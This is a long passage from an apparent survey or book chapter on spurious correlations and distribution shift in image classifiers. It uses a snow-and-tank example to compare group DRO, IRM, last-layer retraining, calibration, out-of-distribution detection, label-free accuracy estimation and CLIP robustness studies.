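Group DRO assumes that someone has recorded the background of every training image and that the new images are a mixture of the same groups, in any proportions. Under those conditions, overall accuracy can't fall below worst-group accuracy, except by chance. But the images within a group can also change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within Waterbirds' minority group between training and testing, and worst-group accuracy fell notably for most existing methods. A classifier could have the same weakness if one of its training groups contained only one type of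 tank in light snow.

### Looking for a rule that holds in every environment

Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, requires labels for the environment each image came from, but not for what is in the background. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example, most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can learn to classify green landscapes as cows. But if 80% of the cows in one country's photographs are on pasture and 90% in another's, the link between cows and green varies, which is a sign that it is spurious.

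Now give the army a second environment with 200 photographs, in which snow agrees with the label 80% of the time. It has 80 tanks on snow, 20 tanks on bare ground, 20 empty snowfields and 80 empty stretches of bare ground. When all 1,200 photographs go into one pool, the snow rule gets 950 + 160 = 1,110 right, or 92.5%, and plain training still prefers it. The probabilities behind the two cues look different, however:

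| Evidence in the photograph | Chance of a tank, first environment | Chance of a tank, second environment |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 95% | 80% |
| Tank-like shape | 90% | 90% |
| Tank-like shape on bare ground | 32% | 69% |

IRM looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. Snow fails this test because a classifier that reports a 95% chance of a tank is overconfident in the second environment. Shape and snow together also fail, as the last row shows, but shape alone passes. The test depends on probabilities. If the classifier had to give only a yes or no, "tank" would be the best answer to snow in both environments, and snow would pass.

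Checking this condition exactly is difficult, so the practical version adds a penalty to the loss. It minimises

Σ R_e(Φ) + γ Σ (dR_e(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)²

where both sums run over the environments. Φ is the network's output, R_e is its average loss in environment e, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The multiplier w stays at 1. If a slightly different multiplier would lower the loss in some environment, the output is not the best possible there, and the penalty is positive.

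In one example, the label is +1 for a tank and −1 for no tank, the loss is the squared error, and the classifier outputs +c on snow and −c on bare ground. The best c is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 in the first environment and 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 in the second, so only c = 0 removes both penalties, but the classifier then outputs 0 for every image and has a high loss. If the classifier uses shape instead of snow, the best c is 0.80 in both environments, and that value removes both penalties.

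Minimising the error in the worse of the two environments would also pick shape here, since the snow rule's error there is 20%. But if snow matched the label 95% of the time in one environment and 92% in the other, the snow rule's worst error would be only 8%, and this method would pick snow instead. IRM could still detect that the link between snow and the label varies. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore argue that IRM can extrapolate to places where the link has vanished or reversed, while worst-case training only covers conditions between those in the training environments.

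The argument requires that the environments differ enough to expose the spurious cue and that the relation between shape and label be the same in all of them. Two random halves of one collection would not work, because snow would predict the label equally well in both. Arjovsky and colleagues proved their result for linear models with enough varied environments, but could not extend the proof to nonlinear networks such as image classifiers.

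### Retraining only the last layer

All these methods are meant to change what the network learns. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that this is often unnecessary. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but about 94% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but on ordinary images it gave the background more weight.

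The last layer of a network sets those weights. Kirichenko and colleagues train a network in the usual way, freeze everything except the last layer, and fit a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. In the tank example, 25 photographs from each group would make a set of 100. Snow would match the label in half of those photographs, so it wouldn't help the new layer predict the label. On the standard Waterbirds images, this method raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Only the small balanced set needs group labels.

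The method assumes that the network has already learned the right features. The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which made this more likely. Kirichenko and colleagues also found usable features in networks without pretraining, except when a very simple cue matched the label perfectly and the real cue was hard to learn.

Retraining sometimes seemed to help even when the second set was no better balanced than the first. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why by varying the ratio of minority to majority images in both stages. Retraining gave a clear improvement only when the second set was better balanced, so the benefit comes mainly from the balance. They also note that Waterbirds contains some wrong labels, which is a reason to give little weight to differences of a point or two between the best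 methods.

### Plain training as a rival

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that some of the published gains came from weak baselines and inconsistent tuning. They built DomainBed, a common test for nine methods on seven datasets, including Colored MNIST and the wildlife photographs of Beery and colleagues. For each test they trained on all the environments but one and measured accuracy on the one left out. Every method got 20 random choices of settings, and they ran the whole study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks. These are some of the results:

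| Method | Average, all datasets | Wildlife cameras | Colored MNIST | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0% | 47.2% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 46.4% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 47.0% | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 47.9% | 51.8% | 70.2% |

No method beat plain training's average by more than one point, however the settings were chosen. Plain training also beat the special methods' published results, probably because it used a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning.

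The last two columns show how much the results depend on the way settings are chosen. Developers normally keep the version that scores best on images set aside from the training environments. In the tank example, the snow rule would score 95% on those images and the shape rule 90%, so the developers would discard the version that had learned to ignore the snow. IRM was well ahead on Colored MNIST when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using images from the test environment. A developer preparing for an unknown winter has no such images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings.

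DomainBed's version of group DRO treats each environment as one group, so its results do not contradict those from Waterbirds. If the 1,000 photographs formed a single group, the snow rule's worst-group error would be 5% instead of 100%, and training would not steer the classifier away from the rule.

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) also criticises the comparison, arguing that averaging over environments hides the worst case, such as the reversed colours in Colored MNIST. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) objects that DomainBed's rules don't address pretrained weights, which may already contain information about the supposedly unseen environment. This could favour plain training, since a special method has less to add to a good pretrained network.

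Other work also supports plain training. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) concluded on theoretical grounds that IRM and its alternatives "fundamentally do not improve over standard ERM" (plain training). *ERM++* (2023) tuned plain training further and, with a newer type of network, improved on DomainBed's version by 15%. Several special methods also improved when built on this stronger baseline.

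*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) still calls the strength of plain training on pooled data "a persistent puzzle". The tank example suggests a partial explanation. With more than 500 photographs from the second environment instead of 200, the snow rule's accuracy on the pooled data would drop below 90%, and plain training would learn the shape rule. Pooling varied environments already weakens a spurious cue, and special training objectives matter most when few examples contradict that cue.

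### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

DomainBed's finding has held up fairly well. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) calls it "pivotal" and credits it with turning the field's attention to rigorous evaluation. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) still compares its method with DomainBed's figures on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. In those figures, plain training scores 85.5%, CORAL 86.2%, group DRO 84.4% and IRM 83.5%.

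For spurious cues with few exceptions, the closest match to the tank example is Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Most of their datasets had only 1,000 images for training and validation. In the versions below, the spurious cue agreed with the label 98% of the time, which left eight training images in each of the two minority groups. One task was to tell dark squares from bright ones when the brightness of the background gave the answer away. Another was to find cancer in tissue slides when the colour of the slide revealed the hospital, and the hospital went with the diagnosis. These are the worst-group accuracies:

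| Method | Squares | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.8% | 9.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Group DRO | 50.3% | 53.9% |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | 88.3% | 45.9% |

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation uses an image generator to alter a training image until the classifier changes its answer. An expert then judges whether the correct label has changed. If the generator has only replaced the snow under a tank with grass, the expert still answers "tank", and the altered image is added to the training set with that label. The method was the most consistent across the datasets, but the expert in these tests was a second classifier trained on balanced data, so the method used information that the others lacked.

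The older methods were also tested at a disadvantage. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to a classifier that was already biased, and retrained the last layer on 32 images that the network had already seen, although the inventors of last-layer retraining recommend using new images. These difficulties are realistic, though, for anyone with few exceptions to learn from. Each minority group had only two validation images, so its measured accuracy had to be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is too coarse for choosing settings reliably.

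The hardest case is a training set in which every image's background matches its label. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that on Waterbirds, this lowers plain training's worst-group accuracy from 64.9% to 46.4%. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) kept it above 90% in the same situation. Its method starts from a model trained on images paired with text and, before training on the bird images, adds a stage that makes the model's features less dependent on the background. The model can't learn this from the bird images, because their backgrounds always match the bird. A control model with the same amount of extra data did worse, so the gain did not come from the data alone.

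### A winter that no training image contains

If all 1,000 photographs come from the desert, snow is a coverage gap instead of a spurious cue. Group DRO can't give more weight to tanks on snow, because there are none, and the worst group it finds will consist of desert photographs. IRM could learn from photographs of two deserts that the colour of the sand is unreliable, but not what whitewashed armour looks like. Last-layer retraining can only choose among the features the network already has. Those may include features useful for snow if the network's pretraining was broad enough, but they would have come from the pretraining images.

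Feature matching can use unlabelled winter photographs, but someone must first collect them. Even then, the method may pair snowy tanks with dark rocks instead of with desert tanks. Augmentation adds new pictures, but their snow comes from the developer's idea of winter or from a reference photograph, and Xu and Goel's styled cars show that such images can be far from realistic.

Kirichenko and colleagues found evidence that removing a spurious cue does not make up for kinds of images missing from the training data. They retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on objects with random backgrounds, which clearly reduced its reliance on the background. Its accuracy improved only slightly on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, because the objects themselves look different in those images.

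Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that anyone who really wanted to classify cartoons would collect a small labelled set of them. A similar set for tanks in winter should also include snowfields without tanks, or the classifier may label any snowy scene as a tank.

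## Whether tests and confidence scores warn of an unfamiliar season

A classifier trained on summer photographs still returns answers after snow falls. Unless somebody checks those answers, its users have little evidence of whether they are right beyond its confidence scores and a growing number of unlabelled winter photographs. Researchers have tried to use both to warn users of errors. They have also looked for tests that would show, before anyone uses the classifier, that it does poorly in unfamiliar conditions.

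### Confidence and calibration

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a score, and the softmax formula turns the scores z into probabilities that add up to one:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

If "tank" has a score of 2 and "no tank" a score of 0, the probability of "tank" is e² / (e² + 1) = 88%. The highest probability is the classifier's confidence. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 88 of every 100 answers given with 88% confidence are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size.

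In the earlier example with two cues, shape was right 90% of the time everywhere, while brightness was right 98% of the time in training and 50% in the new place. A classifier that combines the two in the best way for the training conditions has only two levels of confidence:

| | Confidence | Share of photographs, training | Accuracy, training | Share of photographs, new place | Accuracy, new place |
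|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues agree | 99.8% | 88.4% | 99.8% | 50% | 90% |
| Cues disagree | 84.5% | 11.6% | 84.5% | 50% | 10% |

In training, the calibration error is zero. In the new place, the average confidence is still 92% but accuracy has fallen to 50%, so the calibration error is 42 points. A US Air Force targeting algorithm had a similar problem, with a confidence of about 90% and a much lower accuracy. The confidence scores in the example are still of some use, because answers with a confidence of at least 90% are right nine times in ten. A classifier that used brightness alone would give every answer a confidence of 98%, so a user couldn't use confidence to choose among them.

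Temperature scaling, the standard correction, divides all the scores by a number T chosen on held-out images. With T = 2, the 88% above becomes 73%. But in the example, the held-out photographs would give no reason to change the scores.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured calibration, or how closely confidence matches accuracy, on images with 16 kinds of artificial distortion, each at five strengths. Calibration worsened as the distortion increased, whichever method they used. A single ImageNet network had a median calibration error of 10.2 points, which temperature scaling reduced only to 7.2. Averaging the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting points (an ensemble) reduced it to 3.2, and five networks were enough for most of that improvement.

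*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to natural shifts, such as photos from wildlife cameras in new places and medical images from new scanners. The team trained 420 models on eight tasks. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles of fine-tuned models did best overall.

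For single models, adding irrelevant pictures, photographs of textures, to the images used for choosing T improved calibration under shift but often worsened it on familiar images. A plausible reason for both effects is that no answer is right for a texture, so these pictures raise T and lower the confidence of every answer. For ensembles, the added textures often did harm.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

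Another approach is to flag images that don't resemble the training images. Some detectors measure how far an image's features (the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer) are from those of the training images. Others flag an image when the classifier's confidence in its label is low.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither a classifier's confidence nor its features indicate whether an image comes from a different distribution. They trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then checked whether a feature-based detector could pick out dogs. It scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network had never needed to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped. A classifier trained on desert images could likewise lack any feature that registers snow.

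Even a perfect detector of winter images might be of little use. Suppose a classifier is right on 950 of 1,000 summer photographs and 700 of 1,000 winter ones. A detector that flags every winter photograph and no summer one would discard 700 correct answers along with 300 wrong ones, and let through all 50 summer errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, recommend judging such a monitor by the wrong answers it discards. They found that very good detection scores can give a false impression of safety and don't identify the monitor that catches errors best.

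A tank with a clear outline on fresh snow may look unfamiliar to a detector and still get the right label. It is more dangerous when an image looks familiar and gets the wrong label. If the training photographs paired snow with tanks, an empty snowfield has the features that went with "tank" in training. It lies close to the training images and gets a high confidence score, so neither kind of detector is likely to flag it. Detectors are better suited to a coverage gap, where a condition is missing from the training photographs, provided the network's features respond to that condition.

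### Estimating accuracy without labels

A user with many winter photographs may need to know only how many answers are wrong, not which ones. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to estimate this, called average thresholded confidence, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. The user first measures the error rate on labelled held-out images, say 4%, and finds the confidence level below which 4% of those images fall. The estimated error rate in the new setting is the share of new images that fall below the same level.

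Garg and colleagues proved that this can work even when a classifier relies on a spurious cue. In a simplified version of their model, the evidence from shape always points the right way, with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 10. Brightness has a fixed strength of 4 and points the wrong way in 10% of the training photographs. The classifier adds up the evidence, so it errs when brightness is wrong and shape is weaker than 4, which happens in 4% of photographs. The matching threshold is a net evidence of 2, or 88% confidence. Now compare two new settings:

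| | Training | Brightness less reliable | Brightness less reliable, shapes partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness points the wrong way | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Range of shape evidence | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 5 |
| True error rate | 4% | 20% | 40% |
| Estimated error rate (confidence below 88%) | 4% | 20% | 30% |

The estimate is exact in the second column because the conflicting cues that cause the errors also lower confidence. The third column is closer to real snow, which can cover part of a hull as well as change the brightness. There the method overestimates accuracy, as Garg and colleagues warn it will when the real evidence weakens.

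In their experiments, the estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points for new collections of ImageNet-style photographs and drawings. They were off by 7 to 18 points on four tests where the new images showed kinds of object missing from the training set, such as unfamiliar breeds within a known class. Whitewashed armour could well have the same effect if the training set doesn't include it.

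No method can avoid such failures entirely, because the same unlabelled images are compatible with different error rates. Suppose a classifier answers "tank" whenever it finds a dark blob. In training, half of the photographs show a tank, and blobs appear in 90% of those and 30% of the others, so the classifier is 80% accurate. In the new place, only 36% of photographs contain a blob. If this is because tanks are rarer there, accuracy is 72%. If photographs with and without blobs are each as likely to show a tank as before, accuracy is 83%. There is no way to tell from the unlabelled photographs which is true. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) reports this limit in simulations with numerical data. Its method uses unlabelled inputs to decide which variables to rely on. When two shifts had the same effect on those inputs but called for different choices, the method couldn't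 distinguish them, and its error fell between those of the two fixed choices.

In *Mapping DNN Embedding Manifolds for Network Generalization Prediction*, O'Brien, Bukowski and colleagues (2022) used the network's features instead of its confidence to forecast accuracy. They divided the feature space into regions and recorded how often the network was right in each. For example, the network might be right 98% of the time in one region and 70% in another. If 40% of night photographs fall in the first region, 50% in the second and 10% outside any tested region, the forecast is 74% correct and 10% unknown. In one task, they trained a network on daytime pictures of animals and objects and applied it to day and night photographs collected by Lengyel and colleagues. Across all tasks, the method gave the best forecasts in 13 of 15 tests. It assumes that accuracy within a region stays the same, and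 an empty snowfield would break that assumption by falling in the same region as tanks on snow.

### Agreement between classifiers

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, estimate a network's accuracy on new images from how often different networks give the same answer, which they can count without labels. They first convert every percentage with the probit function, which expresses it as a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.64. They then plot each pair of networks' agreement on the new images against the pair's agreement on held-out images, and fit a straight line to the points. On many datasets, accuracy follows almost the same line, so they use it to convert a network's held-out accuracy into a forecast for the new images.

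For small photographs with artificial snow, the agreement line had a slope of 0.766 and an intercept of −0.266. A network with 95% held-out accuracy would get 0.766 × 1.64 − 0.266 = 0.99, which converts back to 84%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 83%. A refined version of the method also uses each pair's own agreement. These are its average errors in percentage points, next to those of thresholded confidence:

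| New images | Agreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs with artificial snow | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Small photographs with artificial fog | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Satellite images from later years | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 5.5 | 11.9 |

When the agreements do not fall on a line, as in the last two rows, the user has reason to distrust the forecast. The method needs at least three networks, but these can be saved copies from different stages of one training run, with somewhat larger errors.

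The check can fail if the classifiers have all learned the same spurious cue. Suppose several classifiers follow the snow rule from the earlier example, which is right 95% of the time in training, and differ only in occasional random errors. In a place where snow matches the label half the time, they classify about half of the photographs correctly, but any two of them agree as often as before. The points lie on the diagonal, so the method still forecasts about 95% accuracy.

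Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, found evidence of this weakness when they compared ten estimation methods on 29 datasets. They scored each method on how well it ranked a set of models by true accuracy, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no relation. On NICO++, whose settings include autumn, dim light and grass, thresholded confidence scored 0.97 and agreement scored 0.93. On Waterbirds, where the methods had to rank models by their accuracy on waterbirds shown against land, thresholded confidence scored 0.22 and agreement scored 0.47.

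Yu and colleagues attribute the poor results on such data to spurious correlations, which lead models to make confident errors. As a check, they tried both methods on single classes from a dataset without a strong spurious cue, and both ranked the models well for nearly every class. So testing on a subset of the images does not by itself explain the poor results.

One of the other methods scored −0.96 on Waterbirds, ranking the models in almost exactly the reverse order of their accuracy. It rates a model as less accurate the more its predicted mix of classes differs from the mix in the labelled validation images. Every bird in this test was a waterbird, so it would have ranked a perfect model last. On the wildlife photographs of Beery and colleagues, none of the ten methods reached 0.7, the score Yu and colleagues count as effective.

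### Equal on the held-out test, unequal elsewhere

Classifiers that score almost the same on a held-out test can also differ more than their developers expect on shifted images. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the images. On the held-out test, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's held-out accuracy was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated versions. On brightened photographs the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so the spread depends on the kind of shift.

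D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the held-out test but behave differently elsewhere. The two-cue example was a different problem, because relying on brightness gave a higher held-out score than relying on shape. Here the scores are equal, and chance determines which model training produces. A team that tests one network in snow therefore can't assume that a retrained copy will do equally well there, even with the same data and settings.

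Disagreement between copies of a classifier can warn of unfamiliar images, but agreement does not guarantee a correct answer. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings, pairs of copies disagreed on 51% of the images, compared with 25% for ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The copies were right on only 26% of the ObjectNet images. Since pairs agreed on 49%, they must have given the same wrong answer on at least 23%.

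### What heat maps can reveal

Saliency maps and LIME's explanations helped people notice that classifiers were relying on bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs and on snow in the husky experiment. But neither method can show from summer photographs what a classifier will do with snow, because those photographs contain none.

Maps made by covering one region at a time can also miss cues that duplicate each other. Suppose a classifier gives "tank" a probability of 99% for a tank on snow, 98% with the tank covered, 97% with the snow covered and 5% with both covered. Covering either one alone hardly changes the probability, so both look unimportant on the map. LIME would do better here because it covers regions in combination.

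A classifier can also mislabel a vehicle that the map highlights. If it has a coverage gap, it may respond strongly to a whitewashed hull and still label it a rock. Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026), in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, found a related error in segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. They trained models on images in which an object's category was correlated with the scene. The stronger the correlation, the more often the models outlined an object in an unusual scene but gave it the wrong category. The usual score, which measures how well the outlines overlap, could still look reasonable.

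### Holding out a season

A team can instead keep a whole season or site out of training and use it as the test. With labelled photographs from four seasons, it can train four classifiers, leaving out a different season each time. D'Amour and colleagues similarly tested a model that detects eye disease on a type of camera absent from its training images. Ten copies of the model that differed only in their random seed varied more on this camera than on the standard test. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

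Such a test is harder to run than one on shuffled photographs, because the collection has to cover at least a year, with dates recorded and both classes present in every season. Each classifier trains on only about three quarters of the images, so its score may underestimate how well a final version trained on all of them would do. If the team uses the winter score to choose settings, winter is no longer an independent test, and the team needs another season or site to test on. Four seasons also give only four results, and next winter may differ from any in the collection.

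Leaving winter out of the training data can hide a spurious cue. If snow and tanks tend to appear together in the winter photographs, a classifier trained on the other three seasons never learns the connection, but the final version, trained on all four, does. Detecting this fault requires a test in which snow and tanks occur independently, perhaps at another site.

If no winter photographs exist before the classifier goes into use, the best option may be to label a small random sample once some arrive. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 70%, a sample of 55 photographs gives an estimate that is off by about five points on average. The agreement method had the same average error on wildlife cameras, but it used thousands of unlabelled images and many networks. The labelled estimate also doesn't depend on the kind of shift. But the sample must be drawn from the whole season, since 55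 frames from a single flight may show only one field in one kind of weather.

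## Large pretrained models and snow, from 2021

Collecting a year of labelled photographs is slow, and many developers now start from a model trained on hundreds of millions of web images. A collection of that size almost certainly contains snow, dusk and winter light, so it could fill many coverage gaps. But people photograph polar bears mostly on snow, and a larger collection may repeat that spurious cue more often.

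### How CLIP learns from captions

OpenAI presented CLIP, the best-known model of this kind, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It learned from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them online. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another turns a text into a list of the same length. The similarity s of an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their lists. Each training step compares every image in a batch with every caption in it. For image i, the loss is

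−ln [exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ)]

where s_ii is the image's similarity to its own caption, the sum runs over all the captions in the batch, and τ sets how much small differences in similarity count. This is the softmax formula with captions in place of classes. A second term does the same for each caption across the images.

For zero-shot classification, a user writes one text per class, such as "a photo of a tank" and "a photo of an empty field", and CLIP picks the text most similar to the image. If the similarities are 0.27 and 0.24 and τ is 0.01, "tank" gets a probability of 95%. The user doesn't have to label any photographs, but the wording of the texts affects the result. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP does badly with ambiguous names such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. "Tank" may cause similar trouble because it can also mean a water container.

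Training methods meant to ignore the background had barely beaten plain training in fair comparisons, but zero-shot CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on shifted tests by up to 75%. OpenAI argued that a model that never trained on ImageNet can't exploit patterns found only there. Such a model could still rely on patterns that hold across the whole web.

### Accuracy beyond the trend

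More accurate classifiers usually do better on shifted tests too, so a high score in snow may only reflect a better classifier overall. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore introduced effective robustness, which is a classifier's accuracy on a shifted test minus the accuracy that its held-out score would predict:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(held-out accuracy)

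The function β comes from a curve fitted to earlier models. For example, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, report that most ImageNet models lose 12 points on the replicated ImageNet test that Recht and colleagues built, while CLIP models lose only 6. Suppose an earlier model scores 75% on the old test and 63% on the new one, and that each further point on the old test brings 1.1 points on the new one:

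| Model | Old test | New test | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 75% | 63% | 63% | 0 |
| More accurate model of the same type | 85% | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| CLIP | 75% | 69% | 63% | +6 |
| Earlier model, guessing on a fifth of the images | 60% | 50.4% | 46.5% | +3.9 |

The second model has the highest accuracy on the new test but no effective robustness. The last model has some effective robustness, even though guessing only lowered its accuracy. The 2020 paper therefore also measures relative robustness, which is how much a method changes accuracy under the shift. For the guessing model, this is −12.6 points. Few of the 204 models compared had both kinds of robustness, and none had a large amount of both.

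In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues found strong trends of this type for variants of ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs. The trends held across network designs, training settings and amounts of training data. They were weaker for some artificial distortions and for tissue slides from a new hospital.

The trend can also reverse. In the earlier example with two cues, the brightness rule scored better than the shape rule on held-out data but did far worse in the new place. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can produce this reversal, and that spurious cues can contribute to it.

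### Where CLIP's advantage came from

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, and Fang and colleagues considered five possible explanations for its robustness: the number of training images, the choice of images, learning from language, the use of written prompts, and the contrastive loss (the formula that matches images with captions). Earlier work had ruled out the number of images, because training on a random part of a collection lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

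To isolate the effect of language, the researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They then trained one model on these captions using CLIP's method and another on the class labels. Since both learned from the same photographs, any difference in robustness had to come from the training method. Both models followed roughly the same trend, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

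In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a collection of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce robust models. They pretrained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full captions. The network's effective robustness was similar to CLIP's and higher than that of models trained on ImageNet.

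Prompts and the contrastive loss made little difference to effective robustness. In more than a hundred trials with different prompts, it rose only when accuracy fell, as with the guessing model in the table. Networks trained on ImageNet with other contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training images, and that captions help mainly by making such a collection easy to assemble. Their experiments are convincing about the choice of images but less direct about diversity, because they compared existing collections and did not vary the diversity of one collection while keeping everything else the same. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models except under natural shifts.

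### Polar bears on grass

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argued that the usual shifted tests were designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet models, and that CLIP's training data already contained images from those tests. They built a new test, CounterAnimal, from wildlife photographs on the website iNaturalist. After removing unclear pictures, they labelled the backgrounds by hand and kept the animals for which a CLIP model's accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs with the highest-accuracy background went into the easy group and those with the lowest-accuracy background went into the hard group. CounterAnimal covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

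The CLIP model that Wang and colleagues used for this choice recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. A larger version trained on the same images recognised 100% and 90.9%. They used a search tool to find such pictures in web training data and counted 17 polar bears on snow and one on grass. That imbalance could produce a spurious cue, a coverage gap or both.

Across all the animals, Wang and colleagues found that ImageNet models lost less accuracy than comparable CLIP models. But the comparison puts CLIP at a disadvantage, because they had picked the backgrounds on which a CLIP model did badly. Picking backgrounds this way can create a gap by chance alone. Suppose a classifier is right 70% of the time on each of five backgrounds, with 100 photographs of each. Its measured accuracy on each background will have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, and the best and worst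 will differ by about 11 points on average, well above the five-point threshold.

Wang and colleagues also published results for a second set, CounterAnimal-I, apparently built in the same way from the errors of an ImageNet model. It provides a useful check:

| Model | CounterAnimal, easy | CounterAnimal, hard | Drop | Drop on CounterAnimal-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to choose CounterAnimal | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 19.7 |
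| OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/32 | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| ImageNet ConvNeXt-L | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 | 12.7 |

For the ViT-B/32 design, a transformer that divides each image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, the ImageNet model loses 8 points less accuracy than OpenAI's CLIP on the first set and 3 points more on the second. The choice of backgrounds therefore biases the comparison. CLIP models lose accuracy on unusual backgrounds in both sets, including backgrounds chosen without using a CLIP model, but neither set shows that one training method is more robust in general.

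Some of that loss has causes other than the background. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, cut out the animals, placed them on plain grey and cropped the pictures. For one CLIP model, the gap between the easy and hard groups shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5. More than half of the gap remained without any background, presumably because the hard photographs show the animals less clearly or in more difficult poses. As with the camera-trap photographs, cropping also enlarged the animals, so the background may not account for all of the 6.5 points that disappeared.

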